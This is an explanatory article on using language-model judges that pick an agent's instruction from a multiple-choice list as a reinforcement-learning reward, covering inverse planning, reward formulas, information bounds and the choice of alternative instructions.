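# Multiple-choice goal identification by language-model judges as a reward signal

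## What is a judge asked to do when it identifies an agent's goal?

Multiple-choice goal identification is a method of scoring an artificial agent by how well a judge can identify the instruction the agent was following. The judge is a language model, or a vision-language model that also takes images. It reads a record of the agent's behaviour and a short list of instructions, then picks the instruction that best explains the behaviour. The list includes the instruction the agent received, and the agent earns a reward if the judge picks it. In a graded version, the reward rises with the probability the judge assigns to the correct instruction.

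The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) describes how an agent moves from one state to another by taking actions, while a reward function assigns numbers to what happens. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to maximize the expected sum of those numbers, with later rewards usually counting for less. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with its observations and actions in order. Agents built on language models often get their whole reward at the end of the trajectory. In *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, that final reward is a weighted sum of several criteria, the main one being whether the agent completed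 its task.

### Rewards for tasks stated in words

In chess, the rules determine who has won, so a program can compute the reward from the board. An instruction such as "put the red mug in the sink" has no such rule. Someone has to write a program that decides, from camera images or a simulator's data, whether the right mug is in the right place. The next instruction then needs another program. *InstructRobot* (2025) illustrates the work involved in a very simple task, touching a red cube and leaving other cubes alone. The robot earned 1.0 for each finger on the correct cube and lost 0.1 for each finger on a wrong one, and the penalty reduced its contact with the wrong cubes. But this rule requires a program that detects which finger is touching which cube, and it can't be reused for the mug instruction.

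Luketina and colleagues concluded that using instruction following more broadly required an automatic way to evaluate whether the agent had done what the instruction specified. Many realistic environments for language agents still have no verifiable reward, or one that arrives rarely and late, according to *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). Developers therefore turn to language models as judges. The judges in *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* receive privileged information about the correct way to solve each problem. A judge that only has to pick an instruction from a list doesn't need this information, and the correct answer is already available because the training program chose the instruction.

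### The procedure

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put the red mug in the sink. This is the true instruction, written g*. Three alternative instructions would also have made sense in the same kitchen: put the blue mug in the sink, put the red mug in the cupboard, or wash the red mug. The four instructions together form the candidate set, so K, the number of options, is 4.

1. The training program draws an instruction from its stock, in this case g*.
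2. The robot receives the instruction and acts until it stops or runs out of time.
3. The program deletes the instruction from the record, along with any text that repeats it.
4. It renders the trajectory in a form the judge can read: a written log for a language model, a series of frames for a vision-language model.
5. It lists the four candidates in a random order and puts a letter in front of each.
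6. It asks the judge which of them the robot was following.
7. It reads the judge's letter, or the probability that the model assigns to the letter of g*.
8. It turns that reading into a reward and updates the policy.

A prompt for the mug example could look like this:

```
Below is a record of what a household robot did. The robot was
following one of the four instructions at the end.

Record
1. The robot drives to the table. A red mug and a blue mug stand on it.
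2. The robot grasps the red mug.
3. The robot drives to the counter, which has a sink with a cupboard above it.
4. The robot lowers the red mug into the sink and lets go.
5. The robot drives back to its charging dock.

Instructions
A. Put the red mug in the cupboard.
B. Wash the red mug.
C. Put the red mug in the sink.
D. Put the blue mug in the sink.

Which instruction was the robot following? Answer with one letter.
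```

The answer is C. Line 2 counts against the blue mug, and line 4 counts against the cupboard. Only line 5 counts against washing, because the robot leaves without turning on the tap, which it would have done if it had been told to wash the mug. If the record had stopped at line 3, the judge would have had three options left and no good way to choose between them.

Most of this loop is standard. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual version for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that turn images and an instruction into movements. In that version, a trajectory receives a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it does not. Goal identification replaces that test with the judge's choice.

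The deletion in step 3 needs care because many agents write out their reasoning before they act. A line such as "I still have to get the red mug into the sink" reveals the answer to the judge. *AgentBrew* (2026), a method for training tool-using agents on recorded attempts, also has a model work out the instruction from the trajectory, but only after removing all of the agent's reasoning and keeping just the tool calls and the environment's responses. The paper's stated reason is that the agent wrote its reasoning with the original instruction in view, so the text may claim progress where the environment had returned an error. When the judge's answer is used as a reward, the leak is a more serious problem than such false claims, because training would favour agents that state their instruction.

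The rendering limits what the judge can know. If a log leaves out colours, no model can tell C and D apart. *CounterAlign* (2026), a study of training vision-language-action models, notes that evaluators built on vision-language or video models typically leave out the robot's actions and are weak at spatial reasoning. A judge given a few frames instead of a log might therefore have to guess whether the mug went into the sink or onto the counter beside it.

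### Inverse planning

The idea underneath the method is older than language models. A planner starts from a goal and looks for actions that achieve it. An observer can run the same reasoning backwards and ask which goal would make the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people read one another, and wrote it as an application of Bayes' rule:

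P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the prior, the probability of the goal before the agent has moved. The factor before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with this goal would act in this way. To compute the likelihood, Baker and colleagues assumed that agents are roughly rational, meaning that they favour actions that reach the goal efficiently. A parameter β sets how strictly they do so. The higher β is, the more a detour counts as evidence against a goal.

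Their first experiment was a multiple-choice task. Sixteen participants watched short animations of an "alien" moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, A, B and C. When the animation paused, they picked the most likely goal and rated the others relative to it. People rated A and B about equally likely while the alien's path suited both, and became confident once it took a step that suited only one. When the wall in the alien's way had a gap and the alien walked around the wall anyway, people rated B lower from early on, since an alien heading for B would have gone through the gap. The inference about the tap in the mug example works the same way. The best-fitting model, which assumed that agents occasionally change their goal, reproduced people's judgements closely.

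Computer scientists call this problem goal recognition or plan recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal recognition problem as a tuple ⟨Ξ, I, 𝒢, O⟩. Ξ is a planning domain, which describes the possible actions and their effects. I is the initial state, 𝒢 = {G₁, …, Gₙ} is a finite set of candidate goals, and O is a sequence of observed actions, possibly with gaps. The true goal G* is in 𝒢 but is not given to the recogniser, which must return a ranking of the candidates or a probability distribution over them. In the kitchen example, 𝒢 is the set of four candidate instructions and O is the log.

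*Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) shows how to get the likelihood from an ordinary planning program. For each candidate goal G, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions and the lowest-cost plan that does not. If Δ is the first cost minus the second, the odds of seeing those actions under G are exp(−βΔ). In the paper's example, a walker on a grid heads for one of six goals by an indirect route. After six moves, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and about 0.8 for goal C. With equal priors and β = 1, chosen for illustration, C is between seven and eight times as probable as A. The walker is actually heading for E, which stands out from the other goals only after the eleventh move.

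This formula favours a goal that predicts the behaviour over one that merely allows it. This matters for its use as a reward because, as Ramírez and Geffner point out, even an agent that pursues its goal by an optimal plan can appear to be pursuing a different one. For example, the robot's instruction could have been "put a mug in the sink", with "put the red mug in the sink" among the alternatives. A robot that takes the red mug has followed its instruction. But if it was equally likely to take either mug, the narrower instruction predicts its choice twice as well, so an ideal observer would pick the wrong answer.

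Goal recognition also assumes that the agent is pursuing one of the listed goals, which can fail during training. The true instruction is always on the list, but a robot early in training may be pursuing nothing, and the judge still has to pick a letter. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) lists what an observer would need to identify a goal from behaviour alone, including full observability, an agent that maximises utility optimally, and the freedom to design new test environments, and considers these conditions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. Choosing from a short list is far easier than identifying a goal from scratch, but it doesn't make the agent rational. For this reason, some recent work on goal recognition drops the assumption of a rational planner. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one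 policy per candidate goal from demonstrations, including flawed ones, and scores the observed behaviour against each policy.

A language-model judge answers the prompt using what it has learned about kitchens and robots, without explicitly computing any of these quantities. Experiments are needed to determine how closely its answer matches the Bayesian one.

### Three other questions for a judge

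The most common question in practice is whether the agent succeeded. The judge is given the instruction and checks the trajectory against it. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for agents that operate computer software, and returns a continuous score that serves as the reward during training. Whether an agent succeeded is a separate question from what its goal was. If the mug slips and lands on the floor beside the sink, the robot has failed, but its goal is still clear. If the robot puts both mugs in the sink, it has satisfied its instruction, but a judge identifying its goal now has to choose between C and D.

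A success reward also depends on fewer things. In *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026), where one task is to open a drawer, any trajectory that opens the drawer earns 1, whatever the wording of the robot's prompt. Under goal identification, the same trajectory can earn different rewards depending on which alternatives are listed with the true instruction. Replacing the alternative "wash the red mug" with "water the plants" makes the robot's goal easier to identify, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

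Other judges compare trajectories. The prompt in *AgentRM* (2025) gives the judge one known task and several attempts at it, and asks which attempt is closest to solving it. *AgentRM* uses a comparison because separate scores might tie. *GoalLadder* (Zakharov, 2025) has a vision-language model rank pairs of states by how far each has advanced a single written instruction. Both methods compare different behaviours under one fixed instruction, whereas goal identification compares several instructions against one behaviour. A trainer can learn from a comparison of attempts that one robot got nearer to the sink than another, but not that both would have done the same under a different instruction.

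Finally, a judge can state the instruction in its own words instead of choosing from a list. *AgentBrew* does this and uses the inferred instruction to relabel attempts that missed their original goal. An open question removes the need to find good alternatives, and it lets the judge describe behaviour that no listed option would fit. However, it requires a second judgement about whether the inferred wording matches the true instruction, while with a list the program only has to compare two letters. For example, *Prompt Driven Exploration* gives "pull the handle toward you" as another prompt for the drawer task, and a comparison of words alone would mark it wrong.

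### Direct tests of the method

No published training run appears to use exactly this reward, in which a language model chooses among candidate instructions and an agent learns from its choice. The judge's part of the procedure has been tested directly, however. Gusmão and colleagues gave four language models logs of actions from standard planning problems and asked them to score each candidate goal so that the scores summed to one. The average number of candidate goals ranged from 2 to about 20, depending on the domain. Some models made good use of longer logs, while others made hardly any. The experiment trained no agent and took its logs from a fixed benchmark, so its results concern behaviour that had not been optimised to score well with the judge.

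Evidence on the other half comes from related methods. The closest is work on legible behaviour, meaning behaviour that makes the agent's goal easy to guess. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) rewards an agent for actions from which an observer can infer the right objective out of N possible ones, but the observer is a formula rather than a language model. *CounterAlign* trains a reward function to evaluate whether a robot's actions match its instruction, which it argues success classifiers miss. Its reward is a learned score, whereas goal identification uses a judge's choice. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) rewards a vision-language agent for recovering which action led from one state to the next, so the agent itself does the identifying, and it identifies a single action rather than a goal.

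## How does the judge's answer become a reward?

Before a language model outputs an answer letter, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program can read the probabilities of A, B, C and D and divide each by their sum. This gives q(g), the judge's probability for candidate g given the trajectory and the candidate set. The reward depends mainly on q(g*), the probability for the true instruction. When the judge gives an answer a probability of 0.70, that answer isn't necessarily right 70% of the time, but every reward formula uses the probability as is.

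### Six ways to compute the reward

Suppose the robot makes three attempts at "put the red mug in the sink". In the first, it completes the task and drives away, and the judge gives a probability of 0.70 to the true instruction and 0.20 to "wash the red mug". In the second, it never leaves its dock, and the judge gives each of the four options 0.25. In the third, it puts the blue mug in the sink, and the judge gives 0.10 to the true instruction and 0.80 to the blue-mug instruction. These illustrative numbers give the following values for six possible rewards. The logarithmic rewards use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

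| Reward | Formula | Red mug in sink | Stays at dock | Blue mug in sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 if the judge picks g*, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 (an unlucky guess) | 0 |
| Probability | q(g*) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Log probability | log q(g*) + log K | 1.03 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Log-odds | log q(g*) − log of the highest other q(g) | 1.25 | 0 | −2.08 |
| Threshold | 1 if q(g*) > 0.5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
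| Share of samples | correct answers ÷ answers sampled | 0.70 on average | 0.25 on average | 0.10 on average |

The right-or-wrong reward depends only on whether the true instruction ranks first. If the program takes the judge's most probable letter, a q(g*) of 0.30 can earn the same reward of 1 as a q(g*) of 0.99. The agent gets no extra reward for making its goal clearer when the true instruction already ranks first, or for partial progress when it doesn't.

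The probability reward rises at a constant rate with q(g*), while the log reward rises fastest when q(g*) is small. An increase from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.01 to the probability reward and 0.69 to the log reward. The two rewards can therefore rank policies differently. Suppose one policy always gets a q(g*) of 0.50, and another gets 0.98 in 60% of its attempts and 0.02 in the rest. The erratic policy has the higher average probability reward (0.60 against 0.50), but the steady policy has the higher average log reward (0.69 against −0.19). The log reward also has no lower limit. If the judge gives the true instruction a probability of one in a million, the reward is −12.4, so the program needs a floor to stop one such attempt from dominating an update.

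Adding log K sets the log reward to zero when the judge can only guess. The log-odds reward is also zero in that case, but it compares q(g*) only with the probability of the strongest rival. If the other three options had 0.10 each, a q(g*) of 0.70 would give a reward of 1.95 instead of 1.25. The agent therefore gains most by separating its behaviour from the rival instruction it most resembles, which for the mug means leaving the tap alone. The log-odds reward has no upper limit. Against a single rival, it rises from 4.6 to 6.9 when q(g*) goes from 0.99 to 0.999, so tiny errors in the judge's probabilities can change it a lot.

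A threshold discards doubtful identifications, as in some earlier training with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. A threshold of 0.9 would give the successful attempt in the table no reward. Sampling several answers and using the share that are correct is useful when a company's interface returns only text, or when the judge reasons before it answers. A judge that has just written "the robot left without washing the mug" will put nearly all its probability on C, so the letter's probability mostly reflects that one piece of reasoning. Sampling averages over different reasoning. Taking the logarithm of the share is risky, though, because it is minus infinity when none of the sampled answers is correct.

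*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt et al., 2026) compared right-or-wrong, probability and log-probability rewards for training models to write reasoning that leads to a known reference answer. On mathematics questions with short answers, the probability and log-probability rewards performed similarly, and slightly better than the right-or-wrong reward. On long answers, the log-probability reward still worked but the probability reward did not, because the chance of reproducing a long text exactly is almost zero. Goal identification is closer to the short-answer case because the judge only has to output one of K letters. The choice between probability and log probability may therefore matter less, except when the judge assigns the true instruction a probability near zero.

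### From rewards to a policy update

Training programs often sample a group of attempts at the same instruction and compare their rewards. Each attempt gets an advantage, a number that shows how far it did better or worse than the others. A policy-gradient step then makes the actions in attempts with positive advantages more likely and those in attempts with negative advantages less likely. For almost all the rewards they tested, Kwiatkowski and colleagues computed the advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other attempts:

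Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (1 / (G − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ Rⱼ

G is the number of attempts in the group. The three attempts by the robot get these advantages:

| Reward | Red mug in sink | Stays at dock | Blue mug in sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Probability | 0.53 | −0.15 | −0.38 |
| Log probability | 1.49 | −0.06 | −1.43 |

All three rewards reinforce the successful attempt, but they affect the other attempts differently. The right-or-wrong reward discourages staying at the dock as much as moving the wrong mug. The log reward hardly changes the probability of staying at the dock and discourages moving the blue mug about as strongly as it encourages the correct behaviour. The log K term cancels out here because it is the same for every attempt.

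Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards: Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ, where μ is the group's mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing. *CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) reports this happening to a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to answer questions by reading documents. The model improved for 50 steps and then began to break the required output format. Eventually every attempt received the same penalty of −2, the gradient vanished, and the model could not recover. The experiment used groups of only two attempts, which makes ties more likely.

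A right-or-wrong judge also produces ties when it answers correctly for every attempt in a group. If it identifies the goal 90% of the time, independently for each attempt, about 43% of groups of eight contain eight correct answers and give the policy no learning signal. Graded rewards usually preserve some difference between attempts. Another option is to keep only the order of the attempts. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes this kind of ranking in NOVER, which ranks attempts within a group by how well they predict a reference answer.

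### The log reward as a measure of information

The log reward has a precise meaning if the program draws the true instruction uniformly from the K candidates. Before seeing the trajectory, an observer's uncertainty about the instruction is log K. After seeing it, the remaining uncertainty is the conditional entropy H(g | τ), where τ is the trajectory. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

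I(g; τ) = log K − H(g | τ)

Let p(g | τ) be the true posterior, the probability that g was the instruction behind trajectory τ under the current policy. No judge can get a better average log score than this posterior:

Σ_g p(g | τ) log q(g) ≤ Σ_g p(g | τ) log p(g | τ)

The gap between the two sides is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from q to p, which is never negative. Averaging over trajectories turns the left side into E[log q(g*)] and the right side into −H(g | τ). Adding log K to both gives:

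E[log q(g*) + log K] ≤ I(g; τ) ≤ log K

The average log reward is thus a lower bound on how much the trajectory reveals about the instruction. Barber and Agakov derived the general bound in *The IM Algorithm* for noisy communication channels, where a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. Here, the instruction is the message, the policy encodes it as behaviour, and the judge decodes it. The bound is exact only when the judge's probabilities match the true posterior.

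A policy that ignores its instruction therefore can't earn a positive log reward on average, whatever the judge's preferences. Suppose the judge gives 0.70 to "put the red mug in the sink" and 0.10 to each alternative, regardless of what the robot does. The reward is 1.03 when that instruction is the true one and −0.92 in the other three cases, so it averages −0.43. This protection depends on the uniform draw. If the program writes the alternatives by altering the true instruction, the judge may recognise the original from the list alone, and the robot would be rewarded for information its behaviour didn't supply.

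An accurate judge also needs a trajectory that carries enough information about the instruction. *InfoPO* (2026) studies agents that have to work out a user's hidden intent. Its theorem gives the minimum information needed to guess one of M equally likely intents with an error rate of at most δ: log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1), where h(δ) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. For a judge to identify one of four equally likely instructions 90% of the time, the trajectory must therefore carry at least 0.95 nats about the instruction.

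In practice, the stock of instructions is usually much larger than the list. In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) analysed this case for networks that learn to pick a true item, such as the next stretch of a speech recording, out of N candidates. They found that I ≥ log N − L, where L is the average of −log q for the true item. The right-hand side is the average log reward with N in place of K. Their derivation relied on an approximation. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) proved the bound without it.

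### The log K ceiling

Since q(g*) can't exceed 1, the log reward can't exceed log K, which is 1.39 nats for four options. Behaviour that identifies one instruction among 10,000 carries 9.2 nats of information, but with three alternatives drawn from the same 10,000, the reward still can't exceed 1.39 nats. Poole and colleagues point out that the bound is loose whenever the true information exceeds log K.

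When the program draws the alternatives at random, the reward misses some of the trajectory's information, even if all of it would fit under the ceiling. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue for this reason that the score is not a valid estimate of mutual information. For example, a trajectory that fits a quarter of a large stock of instructions and rules out the rest carries 2 bits, exactly the ceiling for K = 4. But each of the three alternatives has a one-in-four chance of fitting as well, so the reward from an ideal judge would average only 1.32 bits. With 64 options, it would average about 1.97 bits.

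The ceiling limits what the agent can learn. At q(g*) = 0.97 the log reward is 1.36, and perfect certainty would add only 0.03. A robot that sets the mug down gently and one that drops it and chips the rim can both reach this level, so the reward gives the policy no reason to prefer the gentle one. GRPO makes this worse by dividing by σ, which magnifies the remaining differences. In a group of two attempts with q(g*) at 0.97 and 0.98, the advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for 0.10 and 0.70. Noise in the judge's answers then affects the policy as strongly as real progress did earlier in training.

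How soon training reaches the ceiling depends on how much the behaviour reveals. According to *Skill-aware Mutual Information Optimisation for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a powerful scoring network should come close to log K after a few passes through the data if the true information is at least that large. One remedy is to raise K during training. In *Variational Option Discovery Algorithms* (2018), Achiam, Edwards and colleagues did this with simulated robots whose behaviours a second network had to tell apart. Whenever that network gave the right behaviour a probability of about 0.86, they multiplied K by 1.5, added 1 and rounded down. Starting from 4, this gives 7, then 11, then 17. The robots mastered 64 behaviours much faster than when training started with all 64.

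For a language-model judge, a longer list helps only if the new options are plausible. Adding four absurd instructions to the mug example would leave q(g*) at about 0.70 but raise the log reward from 1.03 to 1.72, even though the robot's behavior had not changed.

### Kinship with skill discovery

Achiam and colleagues were working on skill discovery, in which an agent learns a varied set of behaviours without a task. The best-known method, *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN; Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018), gives the agent a skill number z at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, estimates from the states the agent visits which skill it is using. The agent's reward is log q(z | s) − log p(z), where q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator gives to skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of drawing z. With K equally likely skills, −log p(z) equals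 log K, so the formula is identical to the log reward for goal identification. With this reward, a simulated two-legged runner called the half-cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips.

The discriminator learns together with the agent, however, and the skill numbers mean nothing beforehand. Skill 3 becomes running backwards only because the agent happened to do it and the discriminator noticed. A language-model judge doesn't change during training, and "put the red mug in the sink" already means something to it. The bound shows what this difference does to the reward:

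E[log q(g*) + log K] = I(g; τ) − E[KL(p ‖ q)]

An agent can raise the right-hand side by making its behaviour more informative or by behaving in the way the judge expects. In skill discovery, training the discriminator also shrinks the second term, so the agent can use any consistent mapping from instructions to behaviour. Suppose a robot always carries out the wrong one of the four instructions, with a different fixed substitute for each. Its behaviour reveals the instruction perfectly, so I(g; τ) is 1.39 nats. A discriminator would learn the mapping and give a reward close to 1.39, but a judge that interprets the instructions by their ordinary meaning and assigns the true one a probability of 0.10 would give −0.92.

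The same property makes the judge's errors permanent. If the judge can't distinguish washing a mug from rinsing it, training the agent longer won't correct this. An ideal judge would also account for how easy each goal is to reach. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2026) shows that methods that ignore this can systematically misidentify a demonstrator's goal. The paper's method learns to infer goals from trajectories, and the goals are physical states that have a meaning before training. This places it between skill discovery and a language-model judge, though it uses the inferred goal for imitation instead of rewarding the agent for being identifiable.

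Skill discovery also shows that skills rewarded only for being distinguishable may not be useful to people. Achiam and colleagues found no natural crawling or walking in a simulated humanoid, and concluded that purely information-theoretic objectives can miss behaviour that people consider useful. Instructions in words could supply some of the missing knowledge about what people want. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect support for this. It trained agents on recorded trajectories with an extra objective that increases the mutual information between trajectories and instructions. The agents completed 82% of unfamiliar tasks in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, against 74% for the best alternative. They still learned from an ordinary task reward, and *DAIL* also changes the learning algorithm in another way, so the gain doesn't come from the information objective alone.

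### One reward at the end or one at each step

With a single reward at the end, every action in an attempt gets the same advantage. Driving to the table earns as much credit as lowering the mug into the sink, although only the second distinguishes the true instruction from "put the red mug in the cupboard". The program can instead question the judge after each line of the record and pay the change in log q(g*). For the log in the mug example, the results might be:

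| Record up to | q(g*) | Reward for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.25 | |
| 1. Drives to the table | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2. Grasps the red mug | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 3. Drives to the counter | 0.32 | 0 |
| 4. Lowers the mug into the sink | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 5. Returns to the dock | 0.70 | 0.24 |

The step rewards add up to 1.03, the same as the single reward at the end, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) uses the same property to divide credit among an agent's searches, and notes that a misleading document can make a single gain negative. If later rewards count for less, the total changes, and the robot earns more by revealing its goal early, even when an ambiguous route is more efficient.

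DIAYN instead gives the agent the full log q(g*) + log K at every step, which rewards it for remaining recognisable. Under this scheme, the robot could wait at its dock for ten more steps after line 5 and receive another 10.3 nats. Without the log K term, the reward would be negative at every step, so a robot that can end the episode would do so at once.

Achiam and colleagues compared networks that read the whole trajectory, only the last state, or every state separately, and found similar overall performance. Scoring every state made learning faster because rewards came more often, but reading the whole trajectory allowed behaviours such as moving in a circle, which can't be identified from a single state. Many instructions can't be checked from a single state either. For example, a judge can't tell from the last frame whether the robot washed the mug before drying it.

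Step rewards have also worked in training language models. Dou rewarded the model for each document in proportion to how much the document raised the log-probability that a frozen copy of the model gave the correct answer, and kept a separate reward for the final answer. The model reached 0.518 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The best version without step rewards reached 0.430 before it collapsed. However, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 24% to 15% in the second half of training. The step rewards also measured information about an answer rather than about an instruction, as a judge of goals does.

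### Noise and cost

Reading q(g*) directly avoids the noise of sampling a letter. If the program samples instead, the right-or-wrong reward has mean q(g*) and variance q(g*)(1 − q(g*)). For the successful mug attempt, the standard deviation is 0.46, about the same as the difference in q(g*) between that attempt and the one where the robot stayed at its dock. In roughly one comparison in thirteen, sampling would reward the idle robot and not the successful one. Averaging ten answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.14 but takes ten times the compute. Kwiatkowski and colleagues note that, for reference answers too, using the probability gives the same average reward as sampling, but with less variance.

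Rewarding every step instead of only the end of an attempt increases the number of judge calls from 8 to 160 for eight attempts of 20 steps each. If the judge rereads the record from the beginning at every step, it processes about ten times as much text as it would by reading each full record once. *A²TGPO*, a method for training tool-using agents, needs only one extra pass through the model per turn because it uses the agent's own probabilities for the correct answer (*A²TGPO*, 2026), but these shift as the agent learns. Dou kept the scoring model fixed and processed all the partial records in one batch, which was about three times as fast as processing them one by one.

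## Which alternative instructions should the judge be offered?

The judge's probability for the true instruction depends on how well that instruction explains the trajectory and on how well the alternatives explain it. Let w(g) be the weight of candidate g. For an ideal judge, this is the probability of the trajectory under g multiplied by the prior probability of g. Then

q(g*) = w(g*) / (w(g*) + Σ w(g))

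where the sum covers the alternatives. The designer chooses which instructions enter the sum, so the same trajectory can earn different rewards. The table gives illustrative values of q(g*) for "put the red mug in the sink" with two lists. The unrelated alternatives are "water the plants", "close the blinds" and "fold the towel". The similar ones are the original three: the blue mug, the cupboard and washing.

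| Attempt | Unrelated alternatives | Similar alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the red mug in the sink and leaves | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Stops at the counter with the red mug | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Puts the blue mug in the sink | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| Stays at the dock | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With unrelated alternatives, the robot gets a high reward for almost anything it does with a mug. It also gets a high reward for leaving the dock, but choosing the right mug adds only 0.07, compared with 0.60 when the alternatives are similar.

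Similar alternatives also make the judge's task harder. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a related ability in *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*. They gave models a question, an answer and two nearly identical contexts, and asked which context supported the answer. The contexts were either records of coding agents or images. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 did this reliably, but open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters performed close to chance. In goal identification, the judge instead gets one record and several instructions, but the right choice can also depend on a small detail in a long record.

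A weak judge makes the reward very noisy. Suppose the judge picks correctly between two similar instructions 55% of the time, and the reward is 1 when it picks the instruction the model was given and 0 otherwise. Correct behaviour earns 0.55 on average, and behaviour that fits the other instruction earns 0.45. If the judge's errors are independent, a trainer needs about 200 attempts of each kind before the difference reaches two standard errors. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, two attempts of each kind are enough.

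### Other tasks in the training set

The easiest alternatives to obtain are instructions that the agent receives in other attempts. *CounterAlign* uses this kind of relabelling to train its reward model. It pairs an expert's actions with instructions that don't match them, so it needs no recordings of failures. Reusing instructions also helps in goal identification because every instruction on the list is sometimes the true one, so the wording doesn't reveal which one is correct.

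If the alternative instructions come from randomly drawn tasks, the agent learns broad distinctions, such as handling a mug instead of a towel, but isn't tested on the details. Random alternatives can also fail to test whether the agent uses its instruction at all. Suppose a robot in a kitchen is told to "wash the red mug" and the alternatives all concern a garden. The judge will pick the kitchen instruction even if the robot puts the mug in the sink and leaves it dirty.

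Agents do fall into such habits. *EVOKE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents in a text-based household simulator, using 812 pairs of goals that shared a situation but called for different actions. An agent trained only to imitate demonstrations chose a correct action for both goals in 19.5% of the pairs. More than half of its errors were actions that would have been correct for the other goal. The alternatives offered to the judge should therefore be tasks that the agent could have received in the same starting scene.

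### Changing one attribute

A program can also make alternatives by editing the true instruction. Each edit tests one detail:

| Change | Alternative | What the agent must get right | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Put the red bowl in the sink | Taking a mug | Which mug, and where it goes |
| Colour | Put the blue mug in the sink | Taking the red mug | Where it goes |
| Place | Put the red mug in the cupboard | Using the sink | Which mug |
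| Order, for "rinse the mug, then dry it" | Dry the mug, then rinse it | Rinsing first | Whether the mug is clean |

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, applies similar edits to trajectories instead of instructions. It drops or swaps constraints, substitutes one entity for another, and makes small changes to high-scoring attempts. These edits are meant to produce bad examples that a judge can't identify by their length or formatting.

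However, editing can let the judge recognise the true instruction from the list alone, as in the original mug list. "Put the red mug in the sink" shares its mug with two of the alternatives and its destination with the third, while the alternatives have less in common with one another. A better list has four instructions, which pair a red or blue mug with the sink or the cupboard. Each differs from two others in one attribute, so none stands out. The program can then draw the true instruction from the four. To check this, the designer can show the judge many such lists without a trajectory. The judge should pick the true instruction only 25% of the time.

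Style can also reveal the answer. If people wrote the true instructions and a model wrote longer, more precise alternatives, the judge could find the true one by picking the shortest. *PerturBot* (2026), a training method for vision-language-action models, addresses a similar problem in combining two sources of training examples. It mixes brief and detailed instructions in both, so their style doesn't reveal the source.

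### Instructions written by a language model

A language model can write alternatives that suit a particular scene, including ones that no simple substitution would produce. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, used this approach to train reward models that watch a video of a robot and score its progress from 1 to 5. Most of their videos showed successful attempts, so they created examples of failure by keeping each video and changing the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a partial success if the instruction is "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure if it is "clean the pot on the stove".

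GPT-5 mini first described the video and planned four ways it could fall short of an instruction. A smaller model wrote an instruction for each, and GPT-5 mini checked the results. The prompts required the instructions to use visible objects, match the original's style and not paraphrase one another. An instruction also couldn't be easier than the original, follow automatically from it, or describe something already true at the start.

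To supply alternatives for goal identification, the model in Lee and colleagues' method should see only the starting scene. Their model saw the video and then wrote instructions that the video did not satisfy. If the robot put the blue mug in the sink by mistake, such a model would avoid writing "put the blue mug in the sink", which is the alternative needed to expose the mistake. Using only the starting scene also avoids running the pipeline after every attempt, which Lee and colleagues considered too slow for reinforcement learning.

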